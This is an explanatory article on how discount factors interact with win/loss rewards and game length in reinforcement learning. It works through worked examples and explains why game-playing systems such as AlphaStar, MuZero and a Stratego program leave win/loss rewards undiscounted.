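# Discounting and game length in reinforcement learning: how undiscounted win/loss rewards shape an agent's play

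## What are a discount factor and a win/loss reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number that the designers assign to events, such as +1 for winning a game. A discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If γ is below 1, a win now counts for more than a win later. If γ is exactly 1, delay doesn't shrink the reward, so a program rewarded only for winning gains nothing by winning quickly.

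Game-playing programs often train with γ = 1, as did DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. This doesn't necessarily make them favor long games. Explaining why requires a few terms and one formula.

### One game of chess

A program learning chess is the *agent*, and the board, rules and opponent belong to its *environment*. In one *step*, the agent sees the position and picks a move, and the opponent replies. A complete game is an *episode*, and the game length T is the number of steps in it, so a game in which the agent makes 40 moves has T = 40. A designer could just as well count each player's move as a step, which would double T. This choice matters because a discount applies per step.

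The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing moves. It assigns a probability to each legal move in every position, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the natural rewards for chess and checkers as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. This is a *win/loss reward*. The chapter also warns against rewarding anything else, because an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and lose the game.

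The *return* is what the agent tries to maximise: the sum of the rewards in an episode, each weighted by the discount. Writing r_t for the reward at step t,

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … + γ^T r_T = Σ γ^t r_t

With a win/loss reward almost all of this sum vanishes. Every reward before the end is zero, so only the last term survives. If z stands for the result (+1, 0 or −1), then

G = γ^T × z

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, derive the same expression for any task that pays 1 for success at the end and nothing before. (Under the textbook's numbering of steps the weight comes out as γ^(T−1). The extra factor is the same for every game, so it changes no ranking.)

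With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a win after 40 steps has a return of 0.67 and a win after 200 steps has a return of 0.13. With γ = 1, both have a return of 1. Small differences in length also change the discounted return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps, for a discounted return of 0.86, with one that needs 17 steps and gets 0.84.

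The *value* of a position is the return the agent can expect from there onward under its policy. If the agent wins half the time from some position, draws 30% of the time and loses 20% of the time, the value with γ = 1 is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With γ = 0.99 and exactly 40 steps still to play in every case, the same chances give a value of 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.20.

Saying that an agent "prefers" a course of play means only that this course has the higher expected return. Training pushes the agent toward that course, but a real network can misjudge positions and play differently.

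### How far ahead a discount reaches

Even a γ of 0.99 discounts distant rewards heavily in a long game. If an agent receives +1 at every step forever, its return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. The endless stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards, so 1/(1 − γ) is a common measure of the *effective horizon*. Rewards lose weight gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 300 steps away keeps 5%.

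The *half-life* is the delay that cuts a reward's weight in half. Solving γ^h = 1/2 gives h = ln 2/(−ln γ), which is 69 steps for γ = 0.99. For γ near 1, the half-life is roughly 0.69 times the effective horizon. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) applies the same definition to how fast past events fade from an agent's record.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a result after 40 steps | Weight of a result after 200 steps |
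|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.015 | less than 0.000000001 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.996 | 0.98 |
| 1 | unlimited | none | 1 | 1 |

Papers define horizons differently, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing numbers. *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, for example, uses "effective horizon" for the point beyond which half of the total weight lies, which is the half-life when γ is constant.

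Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at each step. If a chess game had a 1% chance of being abandoned at every step, with no score for either player, the chance of no interruption in T steps would be 0.99^T. An undiscounted player would then have the same expected return as a player with γ = 0.99 whose games are never abandoned. The average wait before an interruption would be 100 steps, which equals the effective horizon for γ = 0.99. A discount therefore makes literal sense where interruption is a real risk, but tournament chess games don't face this kind of random interruption.

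### Why γ = 1 needs games that end

If every episode ends, the return is finite even with γ = 1, because it is a sum of finitely many rewards. A chess game has a return of +1, 0 or −1 whether it takes 40 steps or 4,000.

Without discounting, an agent that earns +1 at every step of an endless episode and one that earns +1 at every tenth step both have infinite returns, so comparing their returns doesn't show which is doing better. The textbook chapter therefore allows endless episodes or γ = 1, but not both.

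A win/loss reward can't grow without limit like this, because the agent receives it at most once. But without discounting, the value of a position may not be unique. This matters because learning algorithms commonly estimate a position's value from the value of the position that follows. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) states that a policy's values are guaranteed to exist and be unique if either γ is below 1 or the policy reaches an end from every position. If a policy shuffles a rook between two positions, A and B, and no rule stops it, the value of A must equal γ times the value of B, and vice versa. With γ = 0.99, both values must be zero, but with γ = 1, they can be any number as long as they are equal. Both positions could then have an estimated value of +1, as if the game were won, and checking each estimate against the next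 would never expose the error.

The rules of chess prevent endless games. A game is drawn when the same position occurs for the fifth time, or when each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In tasks without such rules, designers may set a maximum episode length. Zhao describes using this limit in control tasks to keep an agent from spending too long in uninteresting places.

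Even when every episode ends, an objective with γ = 1 can leave out something the designer wanted. In an exercise from the textbook chapter, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. The designer asks it to maximise the undiscounted total, but after a while it shows no improvement. The designer wanted a fast escape, but the robot probably already collects the full +1 by wandering until it finds the exit, so escaping faster wouldn't increase its total. One remedy, which the chapter describes for mazes, is a *step penalty*, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape. Discounting would also favour a faster escape.

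### One number, two jobs

In the maze, the designer wants the agent to finish sooner, and a discount would make earlier success worth more. Zhao gives a similar example, a navigation task with a reward of +1 on arrival. An undiscounted agent has no incentive to hurry there, but with discounting each wasted step slightly lowers the agent's return. Used this way, γ is part of the task's definition.

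Designers also lower γ when speed is not a goal. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) observe that the true objective is often an undiscounted sum, such as the total score in a game, and that designers add the discount only to avoid difficulties in optimising that sum directly. In such cases γ is a parameter to tune. They distinguish the *performance metric*, by which people judge the agent, from the *learning metric*, which the agent maximises. The *metric gap* is the performance lost by perfectly maximising the learning metric instead of the performance metric.

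To measure the gap, they built small tasks in which an agent had 12 steps to pick up good objects and avoid bad ones, and the score was the undiscounted total reward. In one task, the agent had to accept a small penalty to get a large reward later, and high values of γ gave a smaller gap. In another, low values did better because the best policy under a high γ took a longer route to reach the large object first and ran out of time, whereas the best policy under a low γ took the nearer, smaller object first and collected everything. They conclude that the best γ depends on the task and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

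The effect of a discount on learning also varies. Zhao notes that agents built on neural networks generally train more stably with γ below 1, even when the objective contains no discount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), in which an agent adjusts the settings of an optimisation algorithm, reports that larger values of γ made planning over long horizons easier but learning less stable. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that tuning γ brought essentially no speed-up in a small grid world with a cliff and wind, although it changed which policy was best. Too low a γ can even obstruct learning. Van Seijen and colleagues built a chain of 50 positions in which "always go left" is the best policy at every γ, so any difference in results had to come from the learning process. An agent with a separate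 estimate for each position learned well at every γ they tried, but when the agent had to share estimates between neighbouring positions, performance collapsed once γ fell below some threshold.

A discount factor (γ) below 1 can make an agent favour finishing early even when nobody intended it to. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) describes an agent that composes formulas for predicting stock returns. A formula's quality doesn't depend on how soon the agent finishes writing it, but with γ below 1 the objective favoured shorter formulas. In tests on 300 large Chinese stocks with γ set to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, γ = 1 performed best. Similarly, if a chess programmer chooses γ = 0.99 only to stabilise training, the agent's objective still ranks a quick win above a slow one.

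### Three attitudes to length

With a win/loss reward and γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, and does not depend on T. An agent that maximises this quantity is *indifferent to length*. It ranks two courses of play equally if they offer the same chance of each result, however long they take. Something other than the reward has to break such ties, perhaps a habit from early training or the order in which the program examines moves, so the agent's games need not be short or average in length.

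The same agent will *tolerate length as a means to winning*. Suppose an attack wins 55% of the time in about 40 steps, a patient defence wins 60% of the time in about 200 steps, and all other games are losses. The expected returns are 0.10 for attacking and 0.20 for defending, so the agent defends. It plays the longer game because defending wins more often, and it would attack instead if the attack's chance of winning rose to 61%.

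A *preference for length itself* is different because the expected return rises with T even when the chances of each result stay fixed, so something other than the result must be making longer episodes more valuable. The textbook chapter gives the example of pole-balancing, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. If the agent earns +1 for every step without a fall and there is no discount, its return equals the number of steps, so it maximizes its return by keeping the episode going as long as possible.

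An agent with any of these attitudes could play a 200-step game, so the length of a game alone doesn't show which attitude the agent has. Telling them apart requires a choice between courses of play that have equal chances of winning, drawing and losing and differ only in length. An agent that prefers long games will reliably take the longer course, while one that merely tolerates them has no reason to favor it.

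## When does a discount make an agent care how long a game lasts?

A discount affects an agent's choices only if those choices can change when the reward arrives. If every game lasts the same number of steps, the discount shrinks every result by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of policies. If lengths vary, the discount determines how the agent trades off winning more often against winning sooner. That tradeoff depends on γ and on the rewards the designer assigned to a win and a loss.

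### Games of fixed length

Imagine a game that always runs for H steps, after which the player who is ahead wins. Every return is γ^H × z, and since γ^H is the same in every game, it factors out of the average:

E[G] = γ^H × E[z]

E[·] means the average over all possible games. With H = 1,500 and γ = 0.999, the factor γ^H is 0.223. A policy that wins 70% of its games and loses the rest has an average result of 0.4, which the discount reduces to 0.089. For a policy that wins 60%, the discount reduces the average from 0.2 to 0.045, so the better policy still has exactly twice the value.

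Adalat and colleagues prove this for agents that receive 1 for success and 0 for failure, and they extend it to the *Nash equilibria* of several agents learning at once, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. When the game's length is fixed, a discount leaves the exact equilibria unchanged but rescales the *exploitability* of a combination, which is the most that any single agent could gain by switching. If an agent could raise its chance of success by 0.10, the gain in discounted returns would be only 0.022 in the 1,500-step game. In their experiments, they treat gains of less than 0.05 in the chance of success as negligible. Someone who applied the same threshold to discounted returns would overlook a large weakness.

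Shrinking the value of a win can also hurt learning, even though it doesn't change how policies rank. At γ = 0.99, a guaranteed win at step 1,500 is worth about 0.0000003, and a neural network would have to tell good policies from bad ones by even smaller differences.

### Games that can end early

Most games stop as soon as someone has won. Adalat and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tasks commonly do the same, ending an episode once the agent has reached its goal or can no longer reach it. T then varies from game to game, γ^T stays inside the average, and the agent maximises

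E[G] = E[γ^T × z]

It can raise this quantity by winning more games or by winning them sooner.

Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. A rush wins 60% of games, and the game ends at step 500 either way. A slow plan wins 70%, and the game ends at step 1,500 either way. There are no draws. (The example just stipulates that the slow plan wins more often. Whether longer games really favour the stronger player is a separate question.)

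With γ = 1 and rewards of +1 and −1, the rush scores 0.2 and the slow plan scores 0.4. With γ = 0.999:

- Rush: 0.999^500 × 0.2 = 0.606 × 0.2 = 0.121
- Slow plan: 0.999^1500 × 0.4 = 0.223 × 0.4 = 0.089

The discounting agent chooses the fast plan and loses 10 more games in every hundred than it would with the slow plan. At this γ, the slow plan would have to win about 77% of the time to match the fast plan's discounted value.

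The plans tie when 0.2 × γ^500 = 0.4 × γ^1500, or γ^1000 = 0.5, which gives γ ≈ 0.99931. At that discount, a reward loses half its weight over 1,000 steps. The slow plan's average result is twice as good but arrives 1,000 steps later, so the delay cancels its advantage.

The discount depends on when the agent receives the reward, not on when the game ends. Suppose the designer withheld the reward until step 1,500 no matter when the game ended. Both plans' rewards would then be multiplied by 0.223, the value of the rush would fall to 0.045, and the agent would choose the slow plan at any γ above zero.

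How close to 1 must γ be before the distortion is negligible? Adalat and colleagues bound it for rewards of 1 and 0. If no episode lasts more than H steps, γ^T lies between γ^H and 1, so

γ^H × Pr(win) ≤ E[G] ≤ Pr(win)

The discounted return never overstates the chance of winning, and understates it by at most 1 − γ^H. To keep that bias at or below some tolerance ξ (the Greek letter xi), it suffices to choose

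γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

For H = 1,500 and ξ = 0.01, this requires a γ of about 0.999993. An agent with that discount will correctly rank any two policies whose chances of winning differ by more than one percentage point.

For small ξ, this condition requires an effective horizon of about H/ξ steps, so a tolerance of one percentage point needs a horizon a hundred times as long as the longest game. At that tolerance, the common setting γ = 0.99 meets the condition only for episodes of a single step. But the condition covers the worst case, in which one policy wins almost at once and the other takes all H steps. A designer who knows that the real choices are less extreme can use a lower γ. Adalat and colleagues also point out the simpler remedy of setting γ = 1. They trained agents with both γ = 0.99 and γ = 1.

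### A very small discount breaks ties

When (1 − γ) × T is small, γ^T is close to 1 − (1 − γ) × T. Substituting this into the objective gives

E[γ^T × z] ≈ E[z] − (1 − γ) × E[T × z]

The first term is the undiscounted objective, and the second is a small correction that favours early wins and late losses. At γ = 0.999993, the slow plan scores 0.396 and the rush 0.199, so the agent takes the slow plan. A rush that also won 70% of the time would score 0.399, and the agent would switch to it, while an agent with γ = 1 would have no reason to switch.

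This is an example of a general result due to David Blackwell. Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, describe its form for two players who take turns in a game with finitely many positions. Once γ is close enough to 1, the optimal strategies stop changing as γ rises further, and they are also optimal for the long-run average payoff without a discount. A win/loss game fits this framework if its result is repeated as the reward at every step after the game ends, so that the long-run average equals the result. However, a strategy that is optimal without a discount can still be needlessly slow, in which case even a tiny discount rules it out.

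So a designer could, in principle, get an agent that puts winning first and speed second by setting the discount factor close enough to 1, but it is hard to know how close it must be. Gimbert and Zielonka leave that question open for the games they study, and in the rush example the answer depends on the reward scale as well as the two plans.

### Which numbers stand for a win and a loss

Adalat and colleagues use a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while chess programs typically use +1 and −1. When there are no draws and no discount, all codings that reward a win more than a loss rank policies the same way. But if rewards are discounted, changing the coding can reverse the agent's choice.

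Suppose the designer replaces the reward z with a × z + b, where a is positive. The discounted objective becomes

a × E[γ^T × z] + b × E[γ^T]

When γ = 1, the second term is b for every policy. If every game has the same length H, the term is b × γ^H, which is also the same for every policy. But if γ is below 1 and lengths vary, E[γ^T] depends on how quickly the policy ends its games. A positive b then rewards the agent for finishing early, whatever the result, and a negative b rewards it for prolonging the game.

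Here are the two plans under three codings at γ = 0.9995:

| Reward for a win / a loss | Rush | Slow plan | Agent chooses | Agent chooses the slow plan if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.467 | 0.331 | Rush | γ is above 0.99985 |
| +1 / −1 | 0.156 | 0.189 | Slow plan | γ is above 0.99931 |
| 0 / −1 | −0.312 | −0.142 | Slow plan | γ is above 0 |

Every row has the same chances of winning, game lengths and discount; only the rewards assigned to the results differ. At γ = 1, the slow plan scores best under all three codings.

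At γ = 0.999, the choice of reward values determines whether making the slow plan more reliable could lead the agent to choose it. With rewards of +1 and −1, a slow plan that always won would score 0.223, more than the rush's 0.121. With rewards of 1 and 0, the same plan would still score 0.223, but the rush would score 0.364, so the agent would choose the rush however reliable the slow plan became.

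So you can't tell how an agent trades winning against speed just from knowing that it trained with γ = 0.9995. You also need to know the reward for each result.

### Discounting as a chance that play stops

The coding effect makes more sense if we read 1 − γ as Murphy does, as the chance that play stops at each step, than it does as algebra. That reading goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which introduced games in which play moves between positions partly at random.

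In Shapley's model, two players choose moves at each step, one pays the other an amount that depends on those moves, and then the game either continues or stops. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes, goes through the mathematics. Every pair of moves in every position carries some positive chance of stopping. If s is the smallest such chance and M is the largest payment possible in one step, then the expected total can't exceed

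M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s

With s = 0.001 and payments of at most 1, the limit is 1,000, the same as the effective horizon for γ = 0.999. The chance of stopping also guarantees that each position has a single correct value. If someone starts with wrong values and repeatedly recalculates each position from its possible successors, the largest error after each round is at most 1 − s times what it was before.

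Under this reading, an undiscounted player following either plan faces a 0.1% chance at each step that the game is called off, in which case it gets 0.

| | Called off | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 39.4% | 36.4% | 24.3% |
| Slow plan | 77.7% | 15.6% | 6.7% |

Subtracting losses from wins gives 0.121 for the rush and 0.089 for the slow plan, the same as their discounted scores from before. The slow plan does better in the games that finish, but more than three quarters of its games don't finish.

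A game that is called off scores 0, and the reward coding determines what that score is worth. With rewards of +1 and −1, it counts as a draw. With 1 and 0, it counts as a loss, so the agent has a strong incentive to win before the game is called off. With 0 and −1, it counts as a win, so the agent can play slowly and wait for an interruption.

*Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) lists this reading alongside two others, impatience and declining weights for later stages, and treats all three as equivalent for every purpose.

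According to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018), Shapley noted that the same methods work when the stopping chance varies with the position and the players' moves. Gimbert and Zielonka likewise give each position its own discount factor. In such games, an agent might care a lot about time in one phase and hardly at all in another.

### Winners hurry and losers delay

With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, discounting makes an agent prefer a shorter game when it is winning and a longer one when it is losing. At γ = 0.999, a certain win is worth 0.905 at step 100 and 0.368 at step 1,000, while a certain loss is worth −0.905 at step 100 and −0.368 at step 1,000.

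Both preferences can make an agent lose games it could have won. For example, suppose an agent is sure to win at step 1,000 but could gamble on ending the game at step 100. At γ = 0.999, it would gamble if its chance of winning were at least 70.3%, so it would accept nearly a 30% risk of losing a game it was sure to win.

The losing side makes the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent in a bad position can counterattack, which wins 20% of the time and ends the game at step 100 either way. Or it can stall and certainly lose at step 1,000. The counterattack scores 0.905 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.543 and stalling scores −0.368, so the agent stalls, giving up a 20% chance of winning to lose 900 steps later. With γ = 1, the scores would be −0.6 and −1, and the agent would counterattack.

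Rewards of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss remove the incentive to stall, since a certain loss scores 0 whenever it happens and any chance of winning is an improvement. But they also make an agent that is winning take more risks. The agent with a sure win at step 1,000 would now gamble on the quick finish even if the gamble succeeded only 41% of the time.

When a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, a draw scores 0 at any step. Discounting moves the scores of late wins and losses closer to that of a draw. At γ = 0.999, a loss at step 5,000 scores −0.007 and a win scores 0.007, so an agent that can choose between a draw and a very long winning line gains almost nothing from the win.

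Discounting can badly distort comparisons with a draw if wins and losses tend to come at different times. At γ = 0.999, an opening that wins 45% of games at step 500 and loses the other 55% at step 1,500 scores 0.273 − 0.123 = 0.150. The agent prefers it to a certain draw, which scores 0, even though it loses more often than it wins. If the opening instead wins 60% of games at step 1,500 and loses 40% at step 500, it scores −0.109, and the agent prefers the draw even though it would win more often than it would lose.

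### Gambling on length

A discount also makes an agent care how predictable a game's length is. The weight γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out (it is convex in T), so ending 800 steps early adds more weight than ending 800 steps late removes.

Suppose a sure winner can choose between a win at exactly step 1,000 and an even chance of winning at step 200 or step 1,800. The average length is 1,000 either way. At γ = 0.999:

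- Certain length: 0.999^1000 = 0.368
- Gamble: (0.999^200 + 0.999^1800)/2 = (0.819 + 0.165)/2 = 0.492

The agent gambles, because it values the gamble as highly as a certain win at about step 709. An agent that is sure to lose would rather lose at exactly step 1,000 than gamble, because its scores are the same numbers with a minus sign.

This can change which plan an agent picks. Suppose the slow plan's games ended at step 500 half the time and step 2,500 half the time, with the same 70% chance of winning in both cases. The average length would still be 1,500 steps, but the plan's score at γ = 0.999 would rise from 0.089 to 0.138, above the rush's 0.121. So the average length and the chance of winning aren't enough to predict what a discounting agent will do.

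Economists study the same choice in people using *time lotteries*, which pay a fixed prize on a random date. A sure win at an uncertain step is a time lottery. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) compares each lottery over two dates with the same prize paid on a known date, their probability-weighted average. Someone who always prefers the lottery is *risk-seeking* over time, and someone who always prefers the known date is *risk-averse*.

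In the standard economic model, people discount a prize's utility according to when it arrives, then average over the possible outcomes. A reinforcement learning agent does the same with its return. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, point out that this model implies people are risk-seeking about when the prize arrives. In their experiment with real incentives, almost all subjects violated that prediction. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) gives the breakdown over five choices. It reports that 2.9% of subjects were risk-seeking every time and 12.4% were risk-averse every time, while most were not consistently either.

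You can be impatient without liking this kind of gamble. *Monotone additive statistics* constructs preferences that always favour the earlier of two certain dates but avoid uncertainty about dates. DeJarnette and colleagues offer two changes to the standard model that allow such behaviour. One of them keeps the usual rules for risk within a single period but relaxes them across periods.

The experiment gives designers a reason not to treat γ as a neutral way to express "sooner is better". Discounting also makes a winning agent prefer variable game lengths. The designer may never have considered this preference, and most people don't consistently share it. A fixed penalty per step would avoid it, because the expected penalty depends only on the average length.

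### When the two players stop being exact opponents

The examples so far have treated the opponent as part of the environment. In a two-player game, the opponent has returns too, and a discount can change how the two players' interests relate.

With rewards of +1 and −1 and a shared γ, the returns are γ^T × z and −γ^T × z. They add to zero, so the game stays zero-sum, and whatever one player gains from delay the other loses. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a software tool for testing reward schemes, uses this form, with two players sharing one discounted sum that one tries to maximise and the other to minimise.

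If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, two players who share a discount factor γ below 1 no longer have completely opposed interests. Without draws, their returns from a game of T steps add up to γ^T, which is larger when the game is shorter. At γ = 0.999, two evenly matched players each expect a return of 0.111 from a game that ends at step 1,500 and 0.303 from one that ends at step 500, so both would gain by agreeing to decide the game early with a coin flip. With γ = 1, each expects 0.5 in either case, so neither would gain from the agreement.

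Different discounts have a similar effect even with rewards of +1 and −1. Say Ann has γ = 0.999 and Bob has γ = 0.9999. If Ann wins at step 1,000, her return is 0.368 and Bob's is −0.905, for a total of −0.537. Now suppose they could arrange for Ann to win at step 100 with probability 40%, and for Bob to win at step 1,000 otherwise:

- Ann: 0.4 × 0.905 − 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.141
- Bob: −0.4 × 0.990 + 0.6 × 0.905 = 0.147

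Ann and Bob both prefer this to a certain draw, and in a zero-sum game they couldn't both prefer it. Ann is impatient, so she values the early wins highly and hardly minds the late losses. Bob is patient and cares mostly about winning more often.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, analyse this kind of trade in games that two players repeat many times, with a payoff each round. Players with different discounts can both benefit by exchanging payoffs across time, with the less patient one taking more now. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* finds that payoffs over the whole series are typically not zero-sum, even when each round is. As both players become more patient, whether the outcome approaches the zero-sum one depends on how patient they are relative to each other.

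Lehrer and Pauzner show that many possible trades of this kind can't be equilibria, however patient the players are. In Ann and Bob's deal, Ann is supposed to let Bob win at step 1,000 if she hasn't won by step 100. But once step 100 has passed, she would do better to keep trying to win.

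## Why do game-playing systems leave win/loss rewards undiscounted?

The main reason to use γ = 1 in games is that a discount makes an agent give up some chance of winning to finish sooner, which tournament players have no reason to do. Developers also like being able to read an undiscounted value as a chance of winning, but this matters less than it might seem.

### Players and ratings count results

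In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe AlphaStar's training algorithm as "designed to maximize the win rate" against a mixture of opponents. They set the reward at −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and used it "without a discount to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games".

StarCraft's rating system supports leaving win/loss rewards undiscounted. DeepMind rated the final AlphaStar on the game's online ladder with a formula from Blizzard, the game's maker, which uses the result of each game, the two players' ratings and the uncertainty in those ratings. A player rated 568 points above an opponent should win about 84% of the time. The formula doesn't use game length, so a win after six minutes raises a rating exactly as much as the same win after sixty.

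Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces from each other, is similar. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a Stratego program called Ataraxos and had it play 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They paid him $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The match score also counted a draw as half a win. The clock penalised slow thinking, but each move came with three free seconds, so a game with many moves cost neither player anything in itself. Niemeijer was, in effect, playing for an undiscounted reward. (He won one game and drew four.)

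The "true goal" argument explains how to weigh wins against each other, but not whether wins alone are enough to learn from. AlphaStar's developers also rewarded its main agents for following strategies sampled from human games, with each type of extra reward switched on 25% of the time. They penalised agents for straying from a policy trained to imitate people. Each extra reward had its own value function, so the estimate of the game's result stayed separate.

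### One algorithm, two discounts

DeepMind discounted rewards in some games but not others when it trained MuZero, a program that learns to plan without access to the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) set γ = 1, which means no discounting, for the three board games, where the only reward was −1, 0 or +1 at the end. They set γ = 0.997 for 57 Atari video games, where points arrive throughout play. With one decision every four frames, as in their tests, a point about 15 seconds away then counts half as much as an immediate one.

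Atari games end too. The longest in Schrittwieser and colleagues' experiments lasted 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, so an undiscounted total would have been finite. The fact that games end makes γ = 1 possible but doesn't make it desirable, so I wouldn't count it among the reasons for leaving out the discount. Schrittwieser and colleagues took their discount of 0.997 from R2D2, an earlier Atari agent, as part of a general policy of reusing settings. They did not argue that Atari players should value early points more.

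MuZero's predecessors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were designed for two-player games with undiscounted rewards of ±1 at the end. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also lists γ = 1.0 for its agent, which plays an online strategy game where each player tries to capture the other's base. The agent finished first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder. Sokota and colleagues don't state a γ for Stratego, but their formulas for its returns contain no discount. They used γ = 0.999 for Hanabi, a cooperative card game scored by the number of cards successfully played.

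| System | Game | Scoring | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Board games | ±1 at the end | None |
| MuZero | Go, chess, shogi | −1, 0 or +1 at the end | None (γ = 1) |
| MuZero | Atari | Points during play | γ = 0.997 |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | −1, 0 or +1 at the end, plus rewards for following human strategies | None on the result |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | −1, 0 or +1 at the end | None in the formulas |
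| Ataraxos | Hanabi | Cards successfully played | γ = 0.999 |
| Generals.io agent | Generals.io | ±1 at the end, 0 at the turn limit | None (γ = 1) |

Another setting, λ (lambda), looks like a discount but controls how much the learner relies on its own estimates of nearby positions rather than on what happened much later in the game. Straka and colleagues set it to 0.9, and Sokota and colleagues used 0.5 when judging Stratego moves. If the estimates are accurate, changing λ doesn't change how good a move looks on average. A good move immediately raises the estimated chance of winning, even if the win is 500 moves away. So an agent with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1 still has no incentive to win quickly.

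### Reading a value as a chance of winning

With no draws and no discount, a position's value is v = p − (1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. Rearranging gives

p = (v + 1)/2

so a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance. If draws are possible, the same formula gives the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. For a player who wins half the time and draws 30% of the time, that is 0.65. Sokota and colleagues call this the effective win probability, and they plot it over the course of Niemeijer's games.

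The practice of leaving win/loss rewards undiscounted goes back at least to the early 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned to estimate each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon, which counts double.

With a discount, the formula no longer converts a player's value into the correct chance of winning. At γ = 0.997, a player with an 80% chance of winning a game that has 200 steps left has a value of 0.6 × 0.548 = 0.33, which the formula converts to 66%. A player with a 66% chance of winning a game that is about to end would also get 66%.

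How much does a developer gain from a readable value? MuZero's search uses it directly. To pick which move to examine next, the search adds a move's average value to a bonus, which is larger for moves that the policy considers likely and smaller for moves that the search has already examined often. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from some position:

- Move A has an average value of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.5 and 60 visits. Its bonus is about 0.10, for a total of 0.70.
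- Move B has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.3 and 10 visits. Its bonus is about 0.34, for a total of 0.89.

The search examines B next. Adding values to bonuses only makes sense if the two are on comparable scales, which is why Schrittwieser and colleagues say they assume board-game values between 0 and 1. Atari scores have no fixed range, so for those games they rescaled each value using the smallest and largest values found in the search so far. MuZero still beat the previous best average scores across the 57 games. The search can therefore work without win probabilities, though using them avoids the rescaling step.

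Matchmaking in training depends even less on the value function. AlphaStar's developers trained it in a league of past and present agents and chose opponents using x, the agent's probability of beating each one. One of their weightings, x(1 − x), favours evenly matched opponents, giving 0.25 for an opponent the agent beats half the time and 0.09 for one it beats 90% of the time. They estimated x from the results of league games, so the matchmaking would have worked just as well if the agents had learned from discounted rewards. AlphaStar doesn't use its value function when it plays people.

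### What is a minute worth?

Anyone who sets γ below 1 has to decide how much winning the agent should give up for speed, and game rules offer no guidance. Suppose a Generals.io agent used MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, and one of its plans won 80% of games. It would be equally happy with a plan that finished 100 turns sooner and won only 72%:

0.6 × 0.997^100 = 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44, and (0.44 + 1)/2 = 0.72

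A turn lasts half a second in the browser version of the game, so the agent would give up eight wins in every hundred games to save 50 seconds per game. If the designer had it act only on every fourth turn and kept γ the same, it would give up about two wins to save the same amount of time. I doubt anyone choosing 0.997 would have either number in mind.

Setting γ = 1 means choosing not to penalize delay, which is right for a contest where speed doesn't affect the score. The reward for a draw is a similar choice. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, an agent is indifferent between a certain draw and a coin flip between winning and losing. That suits chess, where a draw earns half a point, but it would be wrong at any discount for a football league that awards three points for a win and one for a draw.

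### Ending long games without changing the reward

Undiscounted win/loss rewards don't penalize long games, but long games make training more expensive for developers. Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego in training, a total of 208 billion moves, or roughly 1,300 per game. Developers can limit this cost by adjusting when training games stop, without changing the rewards for winning and losing.

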